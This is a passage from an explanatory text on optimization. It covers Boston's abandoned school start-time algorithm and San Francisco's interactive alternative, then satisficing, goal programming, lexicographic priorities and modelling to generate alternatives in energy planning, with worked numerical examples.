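A Boston school bus carries students for only one school at a time, but it can serve several schools in a morning if their bells ring at different times. Suppose a bus unloads at one school at 7:20, drives 12 minutes to the first stop for a second school, and takes 35 minutes to collect those students and bring them to school. It arrives at 8:07, in time for an 8:30 bell. If the second school started at 8:00, the district would need another bus.

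In 1990, Boston divided its schools into three groups, with start times of 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30 (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019, *From School Buses to Start Times*). The groups were supposed to swap times every five years, but the district never enforced this, and most schools kept their 1990 times. By 2017, over 74% of high school students started before 8:00. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends 8:30 or later for teenagers, whose body clocks make it hard to fall asleep early.

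The district spent more than a tenth of its $1 billion budget on transport. According to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses with an Algorithm* (2019), parents could choose from about ten schools for each child, a policy meant to reduce inequality between neighbourhoods. As a result, some schools drew students from all over the city.

### New bus routes without new start times

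The district made one large change to its buses before it worked on the timetable. In the winter of 2016 it launched a national contest for a better way to design bus routes, which staff had until then drawn by hand. The winners were Dimitris Bertsimas, an operations researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his doctoral students Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin.

Their task was a version of the vehicle routing problem, made harder because the cheapest routes for one school can be bad for the district. Long trips that fill every seat need few buses, but they leave each bus less time to reach another school. The team's algorithm therefore produced several sets of trips for each school, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides, and chose one set per school to minimize the number of buses citywide. In tests on invented districts, choosing between two sets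 per school instead of using only one reduced the number of buses by 20%.

With the existing start times, the algorithm's routes needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the manual routes. The district cautiously removed only 50 buses in the autumn of 2017, which saved about $5 million a year. The average ride stayed at around 23 minutes, and families kept their start times. The savings continued after the later reversal.

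Bertsimas and colleagues calculated that if the city changed start times as well as bus routes, it could manage with 450 buses, 15% fewer than with new routes alone.

### The start-time model

In outline, their model for choosing start times is

minimize Σₖ wₖ Σ cₖ(s, t, s′, t′) · a(s, t) · a(s′, t′) subject to Σₜ a(s, t) = 1 for every school s.

Here a(s, t) is 1 if school s starts at time t and 0 otherwise, so the constraint gives each school exactly one time from its list of permitted times. The inner sum covers all pairs of schools and times. The coefficient cₖ measures how bad it is, for objective k, to start school s at t while school s′ starts at t′. Policymakers choose the weight wₖ for each objective. An objective that concerns one school at a time, such as avoiding a 7:30 start for a high school, uses only the terms in which s and s′ are the same school. Most of what people care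 about enters this model as a penalty and not as a hard limit. The team also added some constraints specific to Boston, including one that stopped large neighbouring high schools from dismissing their students at the same moment, which could have made nearby public transport stops unsafe.

Transport is the hardest cost to calculate. Even with only three permitted times, 125 schools have 3^125 possible timetables, or about 4 × 10^59, too many to design bus routes for each. The team used an approximation based on pairs of trips. A pair scores −1 if a bus can start the second trip as soon as it finishes the first. The score rises steadily to zero as the wasted time between the trips grows, and it is also zero if no bus could make both trips. For example, if the score reaches zero at 40 wasted minutes, a pair with ten wasted minutes scores −0.75. The sum of these scores over every pair of schools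 roughly measures how well their start times fit together. When the team used this measure alone, it got too few early and late starts, so it added a reward for spreading out the start times.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary timetable and picks a few schools at random. It finds the best times for those schools while holding the others fixed, and repeats this with new selections until the timetable stops improving. It then starts again from other timetables and keeps the best result. The method doesn't guarantee an optimum, but in the team's tests it came close even when it adjusted only one school at a time.

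### How the district chose its objectives

In the autumn of 2016 the district asked parents and school staff, online and by telephone, to rate start times from 7:00 to 9:30, at 15-minute intervals, on a scale of 1 to 7. Respondents tended to favour times between 8:00 and 8:30 but disagreed widely, even within a single school. At Boston Renaissance, an elementary school that started at 7:30, only 17% of parents listed that time as their favourite. Small improvements in the average rating could require dozens of extra buses.

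The team also lost information about how much a bad time would hurt when it rescaled each person's ratings so that their favourite time scored 1 and their least favourite scored 0. This corrected for people who rate everything high or low, but a parent who would lose a job over a 7:15 start and a parent who merely disliked getting up early could both end up with a score of 0 for 7:15.

No timetable could satisfy most people's individual preferences, so the district turned to broader goals that its consultations suggested people shared. It wanted more high school students to start after 8:00 and fewer elementary students to finish after 4:00. It also wanted to give priority to schools with many special education students, spend the transport savings in classrooms, and do all this fairly. The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs between these goals, and the district picked one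 of the resulting timetables.

The plan did very well on these goals. It reduced the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, a summary of the project, puts the additional savings at $12 million a year, while Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that the plan would free as much as $18 million for classrooms.

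The plan would also have distributed the best times more fairly. According to The Living Library, schools in whiter, better-off areas were more likely under the existing schedule to start between 8:00 and 9:00, the times parents wanted most. An essay in The Regulatory Review reports that 39% of white students started in that hour, and that white students were the only major group for whom it was the most common slot. Under the plan, about 54% of students in every major racial and ethnic group would have started then.

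### From the vote to the withdrawal

The district's consultation reached about 10,000 students, relatives and staff through 17 community meetings and other events. In December 2017 the School Committee unanimously approved a policy that future start times should optimize the agreed goals. The district published the new times the same month, nine months before they were due to take effect.

The plan changed the start times of 105 of 125 schools, or 84%. The Regulatory Review reports that some parents of elementary students faced a change in start time from 9:30 to 7:15. Some families with several children would have had to follow three different bus schedules. Parents objected that children would lose sleep and that they would have to pay for more after-school care. Others said that teenagers would finish school too late for jobs and activities.

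More than 8,000 people signed an online petition against the schedule, and about 80 testified against it. Some parents brought signs reading "Families over algorithms" to a committee meeting, and five city councillors asked for a delay. The Boston branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice also opposed the plan. They argued that poorer households had less flexibility and would find it hard to adjust.

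Two weeks after the vote, the district announced that it was shelving the plan, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue later worked. Bertsimas and colleagues described this as a delay to allow time to adjust the weights and constraints. The district never introduced the new times.

### Whether the model included the size of the change

The researchers knew how to make the model limit changes to start times. Their technical appendix lists this first among the objectives they explored with the district. The modeller adds a penalty whenever a school's new time differs from its current one, and the penalty can depend on the size of the change in any way the district likes. District officials also knew how much the plan would change. They said that most schools had to change their start times to meet the goals for health and fairness, some by two hours or more.

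However, limiting change was not one of the district's main goals, and Bertsimas and colleagues do not report what weight, if any, it had in the chosen plan. Any weight was evidently too small to matter much, since the median change was an hour. The omission was therefore a decision about priorities, whereas Dantzig's diet lacked a limit on salt because nobody had thought of one before he drank the bouillon.

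An example with invented numbers shows what the district would have had to give up. A high school and two elementary schools need ten bus trips each, and a bus can serve two schools if they start at least an hour apart. All three must start between 7:30 and 9:30. The district wants the high school to start at 8:00 or later and both elementary schools to start by 9:00.

| Timetable | High school | Elementary A | Elementary B | Buses |
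|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 7:30 | 8:30 | 9:30 | 10 |
| Elementary B moves two hours | 9:30 | 8:30 | 7:30 | 10 |
| Both elementary schools move one hour | 9:30 | 7:30 | 8:30 | 10 |
| No school moves more than 30 minutes | 8:00 | 8:30 | 9:00 | 20 |

The second and third timetables meet both goals with the current number of buses, so a model with no penalty for changing start times scores them equally. A penalty proportional to the length of each move would not separate them either, because both move the schools by a total of four hours. If the penalty grew with the square of each move, it would be 8 for the second timetable and 6 for the third, so the model would select the third, which avoids a two-hour move for Elementary B.

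The last timetable also meets both goals, and it moves no school's start time by more than half an hour. But Elementary A can no longer share buses with the other two schools, so the district needs ten more buses. At $100,000 a bus, roughly what Boston saved on each one it removed in 2017, that would cost an extra $1 million a year.

Bertsimas and colleagues reported that Boston could greatly reduce early high school starts and late elementary finishes at "little to no cost", by which they meant the cost of buses. In the example, too, the district can meet its goals without buying a bus if the high school and the elementary schools swap start times, but families then have to rearrange their days.

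*Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* attributes the strong opposition, and the district's retreat, to the size of the change. This is the most direct evidence that the plan failed for lack of a limit on how much start times could change, and it comes from people who had wanted the plan to succeed. Still, such a limit would be hard to set without losing some of the plan's benefits. The Regulatory Review judges that a more stable timetable would have been less fair, since stability protects whoever already has a good start time.

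### Childcare and working hours

The families complained about childcare and work, so one could argue that the model should have included these directly. Suppose that school lasts six and a half hours and a parent works from 9 to 5. With a 9:30 start, the child is out of school for an hour and a half of the parent's workday. With a 7:15 start, this rises to three and a quarter hours. But the same change would help a parent who works from 7 to 3, by reducing this time from two and a half hours to an hour and a half.

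To include this burden, the district would have needed to know when parents worked. Its survey questions did not establish this, and the response rate was lower at schools with more disadvantaged students. Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether families with different incomes, and so perhaps different work schedules, preferred different start times for their younger children.

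Limiting how far a school's start time can move requires much less information. Most families have already arranged work and childcare around the current start time, so a change of only 15 minutes is unlikely to disrupt many of these arrangements, and planners don't need to know what they are. UPS's base routes protected drivers' unwritten rules in much the same way.

The district could have dealt with siblings more directly by using its enrolment records. The model can already apply a penalty when two schools' bell times are further apart than a chosen interval, which the researchers suggested for schools that share activities. Multiplying that penalty by the number of families with children at both schools would have discouraged timetables that gave one household three different buses to catch.

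The NAACP's objection shows a related gap in the measure of fairness. The district compared how often each group received a desirable start time, but of two families given the same new time, one may have a grandparent nearby to help with child care while the other has to give up a work shift. The model can measure fairness as the squared difference between two groups' average penalties. If those penalties reflect only how desirable the new time is, the measure can be zero even when the burden of adjusting falls mainly on the poorer group.

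### Poor consultation

The Regulatory Review argues that the seventeen consultation meetings did not make clear how start times would change students' schedules. People could agree that teenagers need sleep without realizing that a seven-year-old might have to be at school by 7:15. Families also could not use the model to see what would happen if their own school's start time moved less.

The legal scholar's essay quotes Joichi Ito, then a professor at MIT, who thought most people would have preferred the new schedule to the old one on the whole if they had understood what the algorithm was optimizing. That is possible, but many protesters seemed to understand what the plan meant for them, and a better explanation would not have changed anyone's working hours. Earlier consultation would have helped mainly by letting the district hear their objections while it could still change the weights.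 Poor consultation and a missing limit on change are compatible explanations, because poor consultation helps explain why the district did not discover the missing limit until after the vote.

Bertsimas and colleagues hoped that an algorithm would free officials from "the political whims of special interest groups". Dantzig had also associated ad hoc planning with such groups. But even with an algorithm, someone has to decide how much an hour's disruption matters compared with a bus or an hour of a teenager's sleep, and the protests provided information about that. Boston's old timetable may have lasted 27 years partly because each group could accept its own part of it.

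### Families who already had good times

It is also possible that the plan failed because privileged families defended their advantage. Members of the MIT team noticed that most critics at the committee meeting came from wealthier parts of the city, and photographs suggest that most were white. Bertsimas later said that parents find it "hard to see the big picture" when a change hurts their own children, according to K-12 Dive.

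This probably explains some of the loudest opposition, but not all of it. White students as a group would have gained from the plan, since the share starting between 8:00 and 9:00 would have risen from 39% to about 54%. Many families would still have lost a good time, and people who lose something tend to protest more than people who gain. But civil rights groups had no such advantage to defend, and they opposed the plan even though it was supposed to help the people they represented. The plan would also have changed start times at 84% of schools, disrupting many families who had never had a favoured time.

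### San Francisco's interactive timetable

Interest in the method continued after Boston's retreat. INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies* reported that a company Bertsimas had founded was in talks with almost 30 districts about bus routes and start times. In December 2020, San Francisco's school district asked Delarue and Martin for help with its start times. A 2019 California law required middle schools to start no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30, and the district had to comply by the autumn of 2022. Its schools had as many as 18 different start times.

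*Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* describes a different approach they took with Zhen Lian of Yale in San Francisco. A run of the algorithm had taken about 30 minutes in Boston, but they now used a simpler approximation of bus costs and could produce a timetable in tens of seconds. At 30 seconds each, 16 runs would take eight minutes instead of eight hours.

The researchers also stopped looking for the single best timetable. They narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand that were "good enough" and would not greatly increase bus costs, an approach that operations researchers have developed into a general method. San Francisco officials explored these timetables in a Google spreadsheet, where they could tick boxes to add constraints. According to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), they could see how each choice affected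 transport costs, community preferences and the disruption to existing routines. Officials could compare disruption with cost before they chose, whereas in Boston disruption had been one of many objectives the researchers could include.

The district settled on its new times by April 2021, with schools starting at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. UVA Darden reports savings of nearly $5.5 million a year. The timetable also aligned dismissal times at many neighboring elementary schools so their teachers could train together.

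A survey in 2022 found moderate approval. INFORMS says that a majority of elementary school families and staff approved, and that the survey covered nearly 28,000 people. That may be the number of people the district asked, since Georgia Tech's *Surprise?* (2023), a student's analysis of the survey data, counts 6,304 responses, 531 of them blank on the main question. Average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale of 1 to 5, with 4.09 among parents who got their first choice of time, 2.73 among those who got their second and 1.84 among those who got their third. The interactive tool helped the district find an acceptable compromise, but families still disagreed.

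San Francisco changed the times of all 133 schools, a larger share than Boston had proposed, so a plan does not fail just because it changes many schools. But the change was easier in San Francisco because the pandemic had moved classes online, so many families had already lost their old routines and had to build new ones when classrooms reopened in the autumn of 2021. San Francisco's officials also could not respond to protests by keeping the old timetable, as Boston's could, because it would soon have been illegal.

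## Goal programming, satisficing and soft constraints

San Francisco's officials chose from timetables that were good enough instead of accepting a single optimum. Since the 1950s, economists and operations researchers have suggested several ways to settle for less than the best. A person who satisfices takes the first option that meets all of their minimum standards. In goal programming, the solver searches for the plan that comes closest to a list of targets. Soft constraints keep an ordinary objective such as cost, but let a plan break some limits at a stated penalty. These methods help when the goals in a model conflict, but much less when the model leaves out a goal.

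### Satisficing

Herbert Simon, who studied how organizations make decisions, set out the idea in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), which he first drafted as a consultant to RAND. Economists usually assumed that people could rank every outcome on a single scale. Simon saw no evidence that anyone does this in a decision of any complexity. He proposed that people set an "aspiration level" for each thing they care about and search until they find an option that meets them all. Someone comparing jobs can insist on a certain salary and a tolerable climate without deciding how much salary a warmer climate is worth. In 1956 he called this "satisficing", a Northumbrian word that merges "satisfying" and "sufficing", as González-Pachón and Romero (2010) explain in *Goal Programming*.

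One objection is that a seller who would accept $15,000 for a house would still rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Simon replied that offers often come one at a time, and the seller must accept or reject each before seeing the next. The seller can start with a high price and adjust it as offers arrive. He thought aspiration levels generally rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce.

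Satisficing also saves a lot of work. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about 10^24 variations. By looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one, he needed to examine fewer than 100. Satisficing in a linear program turns the objective into one more constraint, such as a cost of at most 980, and accepts any feasible plan.

Suppose a depot must deliver 100 parcels a day. It can deliver 80 in normal hours and 4 more for each hour of overtime, and it wants at most 2 hours of overtime. No plan meets both standards, because 100 parcels take 5 hours of overtime. If the manager settles for at least 90 parcels and at most 3 hours of overtime, anything from 2.5 to 3 hours is acceptable. A manager who starts with no overtime and adds half an hour at a time will stop at 2.5 hours, while one who works down from 5 hours will stop at 3. The result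 depends on the order of the search, which Simon said no theory could predict.

### Targets and deviations

Goal programming began in 1955 with a problem about executive pay, which Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson addressed in *Optimal Estimation of Executive Compensation by Linear Programming*. The paper grew out of work for a division of General Electric. González-Pachón and Romero explain that the pay formula had to meet conditions that ruled out ordinary regression. Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson instead minimized the sum of the absolute errors, using separate variables for positive and negative errors. In 1961, Charnes and Cooper introduced the name "goal programming" for a way to find a compromise when the constraints of a linear program contradict one another.

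Each goal has the form

f(x) + under − over = target.

Here f(x) is what the plan achieves, and "under" and "over" are the amounts by which it misses the target. The modeller decides which deviations are unwanted and minimizes those. For the depot, the unwanted deviations are u, the number of undelivered parcels, and o, the hours of overtime beyond 2. With a weight of a on each parcel and b on each hour, the model is

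minimize au + bo subject to 80 + 4h + u ≥ 100, h − o ≤ 2, and h, u, o ≥ 0,

where h is the number of overtime hours.

Between 2 and 5 hours, each additional hour delivers four more parcels. If b is less than 4 times a, every hour is worth adding, and the optimum is 5 hours. If b is more than 4 times a, the optimum is 2 hours, with 12 parcels left in the depot. Raising b/a from 3.9 to 4.1 therefore changes the plan by three hours and 12 parcels. The haulier's lorries switched roads just as abruptly, because a linear objective has an optimum at a corner.

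Another version minimizes the larger of the two deviations. It gives 4.4 hours of overtime and 97.6 parcels, which we can read as a daily average. It misses each goal by 2.4.

| Method | Overtime hours | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Both goals as hard constraints | No feasible plan | No feasible plan |
| Weighted, with an hour counting for less than 4 parcels | 5 | 100 |
| Weighted, with an hour counting for more than 4 parcels | 2 | 88 |
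| Smallest possible largest deviation | 4.4 | 97.6 |
| Strict priority for parcels | 5 | 100 |
| Strict priority for overtime | 2 | 88 |

Ogryczak (1994), in *A Goal Programming model of the reference point method*, found the same pattern in a small test problem with two quantities to minimize. With targets of 2 and 3, the weighted version gave 2 and 6, meeting the first target exactly and missing the second by 3. Minimizing the larger deviation gave 3.71 and 4.71, missing both targets by 1.71.

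González-Pachón and Romero warn that weighted goals can produce results "extremely biased" against one goal, while minimizing the largest deviation can give poor results overall. They describe a compromise that minimizes (1 − λ) times the largest deviation plus λ times the weighted sum, with λ between 0 and 1. If an hour and a parcel have equal weight, the depot's optimum still jumps under this compromise, from 4.4 hours for any λ below 0.25 to 5 hours for any λ above it.

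### Soft constraints and rising penalties

The weight on a deviation works like the penalty on a soft constraint, such as the haulier's charge for each village trip after the twentieth. If the depot drops its limit on overtime, pays $30 for each overtime hour and minimizes its total cost, including a flat penalty for each late parcel, a small change in that penalty can again make the plan jump. One hour of overtime avoids four penalties, so the best plan uses no overtime when the penalty is $7 a parcel and 5 hours when it is $8.

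A penalty that rises with the size of the violation can produce a plan in between. If the first 10 late parcels cost $5 each and any others cost $10 each, the depot works 2.5 hours of overtime and delivers 90 parcels. Overtime saves $40 an hour in penalties up to that point and $20 an hour after it. This is still a linear program, but the optimum is at 10 late parcels only because the modeller chose to raise the penalty there. The depot therefore has to find out how many late parcels its customers will tolerate, just as the haulier had to find out the villagers' limit.

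González-Pachón and Romero call it a very strong assumption that every unit of deviation matters equally, however far the plan is from the target. They describe variants that replace a single target with an acceptable range.

### Plans that are worse than they need to be

Critics of goal programming pointed out that it can return a dominated plan, one that could be improved on some goal without getting worse on any other. Ogryczak's test problem minimizes x₁ and x₂ subject to 3x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 30, x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ ≥ 3. If both targets are 5, goal programming selects the plan (5, 5) because it meets both exactly. But (4.29, 4.29) is also feasible and is better on both goals.

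González-Pachón and Romero think that critics made "a mountain out of a molehill", because small changes to the model prevent the problem. One change adds a final step that rewards a plan for doing better than its targets. Ogryczak builds such a reward into the objective, and his version returned an undominated plan for all eight pairs of targets he tried. A satisficer could also answer that a plan meeting every standard is good enough, but this is less convincing when finding a better plan would take no extra effort.

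### Weights and units

A second criticism is that the weights are arbitrary. Even the apparently balanced answer of 4.4 hours depends on treating one undelivered parcel as equal to one excess hour. If the depot measures overtime in minutes instead, minimizing the larger deviation gives about 2.2 hours, with 11.25 undelivered parcels and 11.25 excess minutes.

The usual remedy is to divide each deviation by its target. A parcel is then 1% of its target and an hour of overtime is 50%, so the weighted version gives 2 hours. This removes the effect of the units, but it gives an hour of overtime 50 times the weight of a parcel only because the overtime target is small. *Mixed Integer Goal Programming for Personalized Meal Optimization with User-Defined Serving Granularity* (Aguilera Moreno, 2026) uses the same method to plan meals. With targets of 600 calories and 45 grams of protein, being off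 by a gram of protein counts about 13 times as much as being off by a calorie. That balance may be reasonable, but it comes from the sizes of the targets, not from evidence about the eater's health.

González-Pachón and Romero suggest deriving weights from people's comparisons between pairs of goals, or varying the weights to see whether the plan changes. Varying the weights works well for the depot because the plan changes only at a ratio of 4. The manager doesn't need exact weights and can just decide whether an hour of overtime is worse than four late parcels. With dozens of goals, as in a school timetable, there may be too many such questions for anyone to answer.

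### Strict priorities

Modellers can avoid weights by ranking the goals. The solver first does as well as possible on the most important goal, then on the next one without worsening the first, and so on. This is called lexicographic goal programming, after the way a dictionary orders words by their first letter before their second. *An Efficient Application of Goal Programming to Tackle Multiobjective Problems* (2025) describes deviations from a higher-ranked goal as "infinitely more important" than deviations from a lower one.

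That can be absurd. If the depot puts overtime first, it will stop at 2 hours even on a day when one more minute would deliver all the remaining parcels. Strict priorities make more sense when the top goal should outweigh everything below it. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) mentions a vehicle that has to enter a bike lane to avoid a crash. Listing every such exception in advance is often impractical, but a ranking of the rules lets the planner resolve conflicts as they arise.

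*Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) notes that in a linear program, ranking goals strictly gives the same optimal solutions as a weighted sum with sufficiently uneven weights. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) uses this fact and gives completed repair work a very large weight so that it takes priority over travel costs. In the depot, a weight ratio above 4 is enough to have the same effect as ranking overtime first.

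A recent study of home care measured what strict priorities gain and lose. Kieu, Do and To (2026), in *Continuity-First Lexicographic Optimization for Home-Care Resource Allocation*, assigned carers to visits in 48 synthetic test cases, each with 30 or 40 patients and 10 to 25 carers. They considered three goals:

- continuity, measured by how many extra carers a patient sees for repeated visits of the same type
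- overtime, measured in visits beyond each carer's regular allowance
- compatibility, a score from 0 to 4 for how well a carer suits each visit.

An earlier model had added continuity, overtime and compatibility into one score, in which one point of compatibility could make up for one extra carer. Kieu and colleagues instead ranked the three goals in that order of priority. Continuity and overtime both improved in 42 of the 48 cases, and neither got worse in any case. The median reductions were 5.5 extra carers and 12 units of overtime. Compatibility fell in every case, by a median of 6.3%.

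Kieu and colleagues then allowed one more extra carer than the minimum. This raised the compatibility score by a median of 8 points, enough to turn two of the worst possible matches into two of the best. A provider might well accept an extra carer for that improvement, but a strict ranking of goals rules it out. The order of the top two goals mattered much less. Putting overtime ahead of continuity changed the results in only three cases, each time by one extra carer and one unit of overtime.

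Another problem with ranking many goals is that once only one plan remains, the goals further down the list can't affect the choice. The depot has only one plan left after ranking parcels and overtime, so a third goal, such as finishing before dark, would make no difference. González-Pachón and Romero cite a review of more than 20 published applications, all but one of which had at least one priority level with no effect. Over a quarter of the goals were redundant in this way. A client could see their goal in such a model and wrongly believe it had influenced the plan.

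### Goals that nobody listed

The methods described so far deal with conflicts between goals in the model, but do little for goals left out of it. The home-care study's model, for example, leaves out travel. It prevents a carer from making two visits at once, but it could give the carer consecutive visits at opposite ends of a city. Changing the weights or the ranking would not reliably prevent this, because the model ignores distance when it scores plans. Putting continuity first might even lengthen some journeys, if the provider can no longer send the nearest carer. Kieu and colleagues acknowledge the omission and suggest adding routes in future work.

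Aguilera Moreno's meal planner has targets only for calories, protein, carbohydrate and fat. In one example, it plans a lunch from eight foods, and the solution includes about 190 grams of broccoli when fractional servings are allowed. When servings must be whole numbers, the best plan is chicken, rice, sweet potato and a spoonful of olive oil, with no broccoli, and it comes within 2.4% of every target. In another example, requiring whole servings raises the broccoli from about 85 grams to 250. The model has no goal for vitamins or fibre, so the amount of broccoli depends on which combination of servings best fits the four targets. Users can require a minimum serving, but they first have to notice that something is missing.

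Soft targets can also remove a useful warning. Aguilera Moreno compared the planner with a model that required each of the four quantities to be within 5% of its target. The strict model found no meal in 140 of 270 tests, while the planner always returned one. But in one example that required at least one serving of each of eight foods, the planner's meal had 121% more fat than the target. The software reports such deviations, but someone who read only the menu would miss them. When a solver reports "infeasible" instead, people have to re-examine their constraints and may think of one they had forgotten.

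Settling for less than the optimum can leave slack that protects an unlisted goal. Suppose the haulier now sends 20 lorries a day through the village, at a cost of 980, and does not know that the villagers would object to more. If the firm accepts the first plan it considers that costs no more than 980, and it starts with its current plan, it will keep that plan and the villagers will be satisfied. But it would also accept sending all 100 lorries through the village if it considered that plan first. If the target were 950, every plan that met it would send at least 50 lorries through the village.

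Goal programming with a cost target of 980 has the same weakness. Every plan with 20 or more village trips meets the target, so the solver could return any of them. The repair for dominated plans makes this worse, because it adds a reward for spending less than the target and the optimum is again 100 village trips. The repair removes slack that is wasteful by the listed goals, but that slack may make the plan tolerable to someone else. Keeping it is safer if people compare several near-optimal plans before choosing one.

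A target based on current practice can also stand in for unlisted goals, as UPS's base routes did. But it protects people only if current practice already keeps within their limits. If the haulier had always sent 60 lorries through the village, a target of 60 would preserve a plan the villagers had never accepted.

Simon's account of satisficing allows for people discovering a goal late. He criticized the classical theory of choice for leaving no room for "unanticipated consequences", and noted that people may not know how much they like cheese until they have eaten it. Dantzig learned about the salt in bouillon cubes the same way. A person who tries an option can reject it for a reason they never thought to write down, which a solver that checks a plan against written aspiration levels can't do, however modest the levels are.

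## Generating alternatives for what the model leaves out

People often notice that a constraint is missing only when they see a plan that breaks it. Modelling to generate alternatives (MGA) gives them more plans to look at. The solver first finds the optimum, then searches for very different plans that cost only a little more. People can reject some of these for reasons the model does not include. Engineers developed MGA for public planning around 1980, and it has since become popular with energy system modellers.

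### The argument against a single answer

Brill (1979), in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, criticized the hope that a model could give public planners "the answer". *Some Simple-Minded Observations on the Role of Optimization in Public Systems Decision-Making* had already described public problems as often ill-defined, with fuzzy constraints and vague objectives. Some modellers tried to address this by including several objectives, such as cost and pollution, and discarding dominated plans. Brill pointed out that if the model omits something important, the best plan may be among the discarded ones.

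Suppose a water authority compares two sites for a reservoir. The first costs 100 and causes 50 units of pollution, while the second costs 103 and causes 52. An analysis of cost and pollution alone would discard the second site, and so would goal programming's repair for dominated plans. But if a reservoir at the first site would flood a village, most people might prefer the second.

*Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (Brill, Chang and Hopkins, 1982) argues that the authority can't always complete its model by asking people what else matters, because some issues are qualitative, some are unknown, and decision-makers keep others to themselves. An official may not want to say in public which neighbourhood they are protecting, but they can still pick a plan that protects it if someone offers them one. Brill wanted planners to use models to generate such alternatives and to stimulate their own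 ideas.

### Hop, Skip and Jump

Brill, Chang and Hopkins called their method Hop, Skip and Jump (HSJ). Pedersen, Victoria and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems*, describe how it works:

1. Find the optimum of the original model.
2. Turn the cost into a constraint, with a margin above the lowest possible cost.
3. Minimize the use of everything that earlier plans used.
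4. Repeat the third step until there are enough plans.

Suppose a region needs 100 units of electricity. Wind costs 50 a unit, solar 52 and nuclear 54. With w, s and n for the amounts of each, the model is

minimize 50w + 52s + 54n subject to w + s + n = 100, and w, s, n ≥ 0.

The optimum is all wind and costs 5,000. A 5% margin allows any plan that costs up to 5,250. HSJ next minimizes w within that budget, which gives a plan with no wind. It then minimizes w + s, which gives as much nuclear power as the budget allows, with wind, the cheapest source, making up the rest.

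| Plan | Wind | Solar | Nuclear | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 100 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Least wind | 0 | 100 | 0 | 5,200 |
| Least wind and solar | 37.5 | 0 | 62.5 | 5,250 |

Now suppose residents would accept at most 40 units of wind, but the planners don't know this. Of the three plans, only the optimum exceeds the limit. The planners don't need to know about the limit in advance, as long as they show all three plans to someone who does.

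HSJ would also have helped the haulier. With a 10% margin on the original cost of 900, minimizing village trips sends 10 lorries through the village and 90 round it, at a cost of 990. The villagers would accept this plan, though it costs 10 more than the cheapest one they would accept. If they explain why they like it, the firm can add their cap of 20 lorries to the model and save the difference.

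The method doesn't always lead to a new plan. In the electricity example, minimizing wind doesn't guarantee the all-solar plan, because any plan with no wind and up to 25 units of nuclear is within the budget. If the solver returned 80 units of solar and 20 of nuclear, all three sources would count as used. The next step would then minimize their total, which is 100 in every plan. A version documented by Tulipa Energy penalizes only the sources in the latest plan. After the all-solar plan, it would minimize solar alone, and the solver could return to all wind.

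Brill, Chang and Hopkins tried HSJ on a land-use problem from a regional planning commission. The method produced plans that did well on the modelled objectives but had drastically different patterns of land use.

### Energy models and the flat optimum

In *Using modeling to generate alternatives (MGA) to expand our thinking*, DeCarolis (2011) brought the method to energy planning with a simple model of the US electricity sector. Modellers had been responding to uncertainty by building larger and more complex models, which DeCarolis thought often gave little insight. Energy planning also has many constraints that are hard to write down. In *Diverse Solutions in Energy System Optimization*, Sinha (2024) gives the example of a least-cost strategy that adds nuclear power that the public may not accept.

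MGA is useful in energy planning because very different systems can cost almost the same. In *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives* (2025), Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues compared six studies of Europe, individual European countries and the western United States. If planners accept a cost 2% above the minimum, wind capacity can change by as much as 47% of the system's total renewable capacity, and solar capacity by as much as 68%. These are the largest changes in the six studies, so other systems may be less flexible.

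The flatness of the optimum is also a reason to distrust it. In the three-source example, the all-wind plan costs 4% less than the all-solar plan. If wind turned out to cost 53 a unit instead of 50, the all-solar plan would be cheaper. Few people can forecast the price of electricity equipment decades ahead to within 6%, so the saving may not be real.

### Britain's electricity from 1990 to 2014

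In *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?* (2016), Evelina Trutnevyte modelled the cheapest path for British electricity from 1990 to 2014, using historical costs and demand, then used the same method to calculate the cost of what Britain actually built. The real path cost 16% more than the optimum with future costs discounted at 3.5% a year, and 12% more at 8%. To check whether errors in the data could explain the gap, she ran the model 500 times at each rate with different costs, demand and technology data, and the gap ranged from 9% to 23%.

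Some of the extra cost came from goals that the model did not include. In the early 1990s Britain built gas power stations much faster than in the optimal plan, which had more coal and nuclear power. The regulator wanted new companies to enter a market dominated by coal, so it let regional electricity companies pass the cost of gas power on to their customers. It did so despite evidence that the new stations could be more expensive than the ones they replaced. After 2005 Britain built renewable power because of climate policy, which the model also left out.

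But the model also had perfect foresight. It accounted for the rise in gas prices after 2000 and the fall in demand after 2008, which investors in 1990 could not have known about. Up to 2004, the real path had cost only about 5% more than the optimum, and much of the gap opened later. The 9–23% gap therefore reflects both the pursuit of other goals and investors' inability to foresee the future. Trutnevyte suggests repeating the test with the costs people expected at the time, which would help separate the two.

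She also generated 500 near-optimal plans at each discount rate, and the real cost fell within their range. This is weak support for MGA, because she had set the margins at 23% and 17%, the largest gaps in her earlier runs. The range of capacities is more informative, with coal, gas, oil, nuclear and imports each varying by 10 to 40 gigawatts. She says only "sheer luck" would make any one of these plans match what happened, so modellers should use them to find the highest and lowest plausible amounts of each technology.

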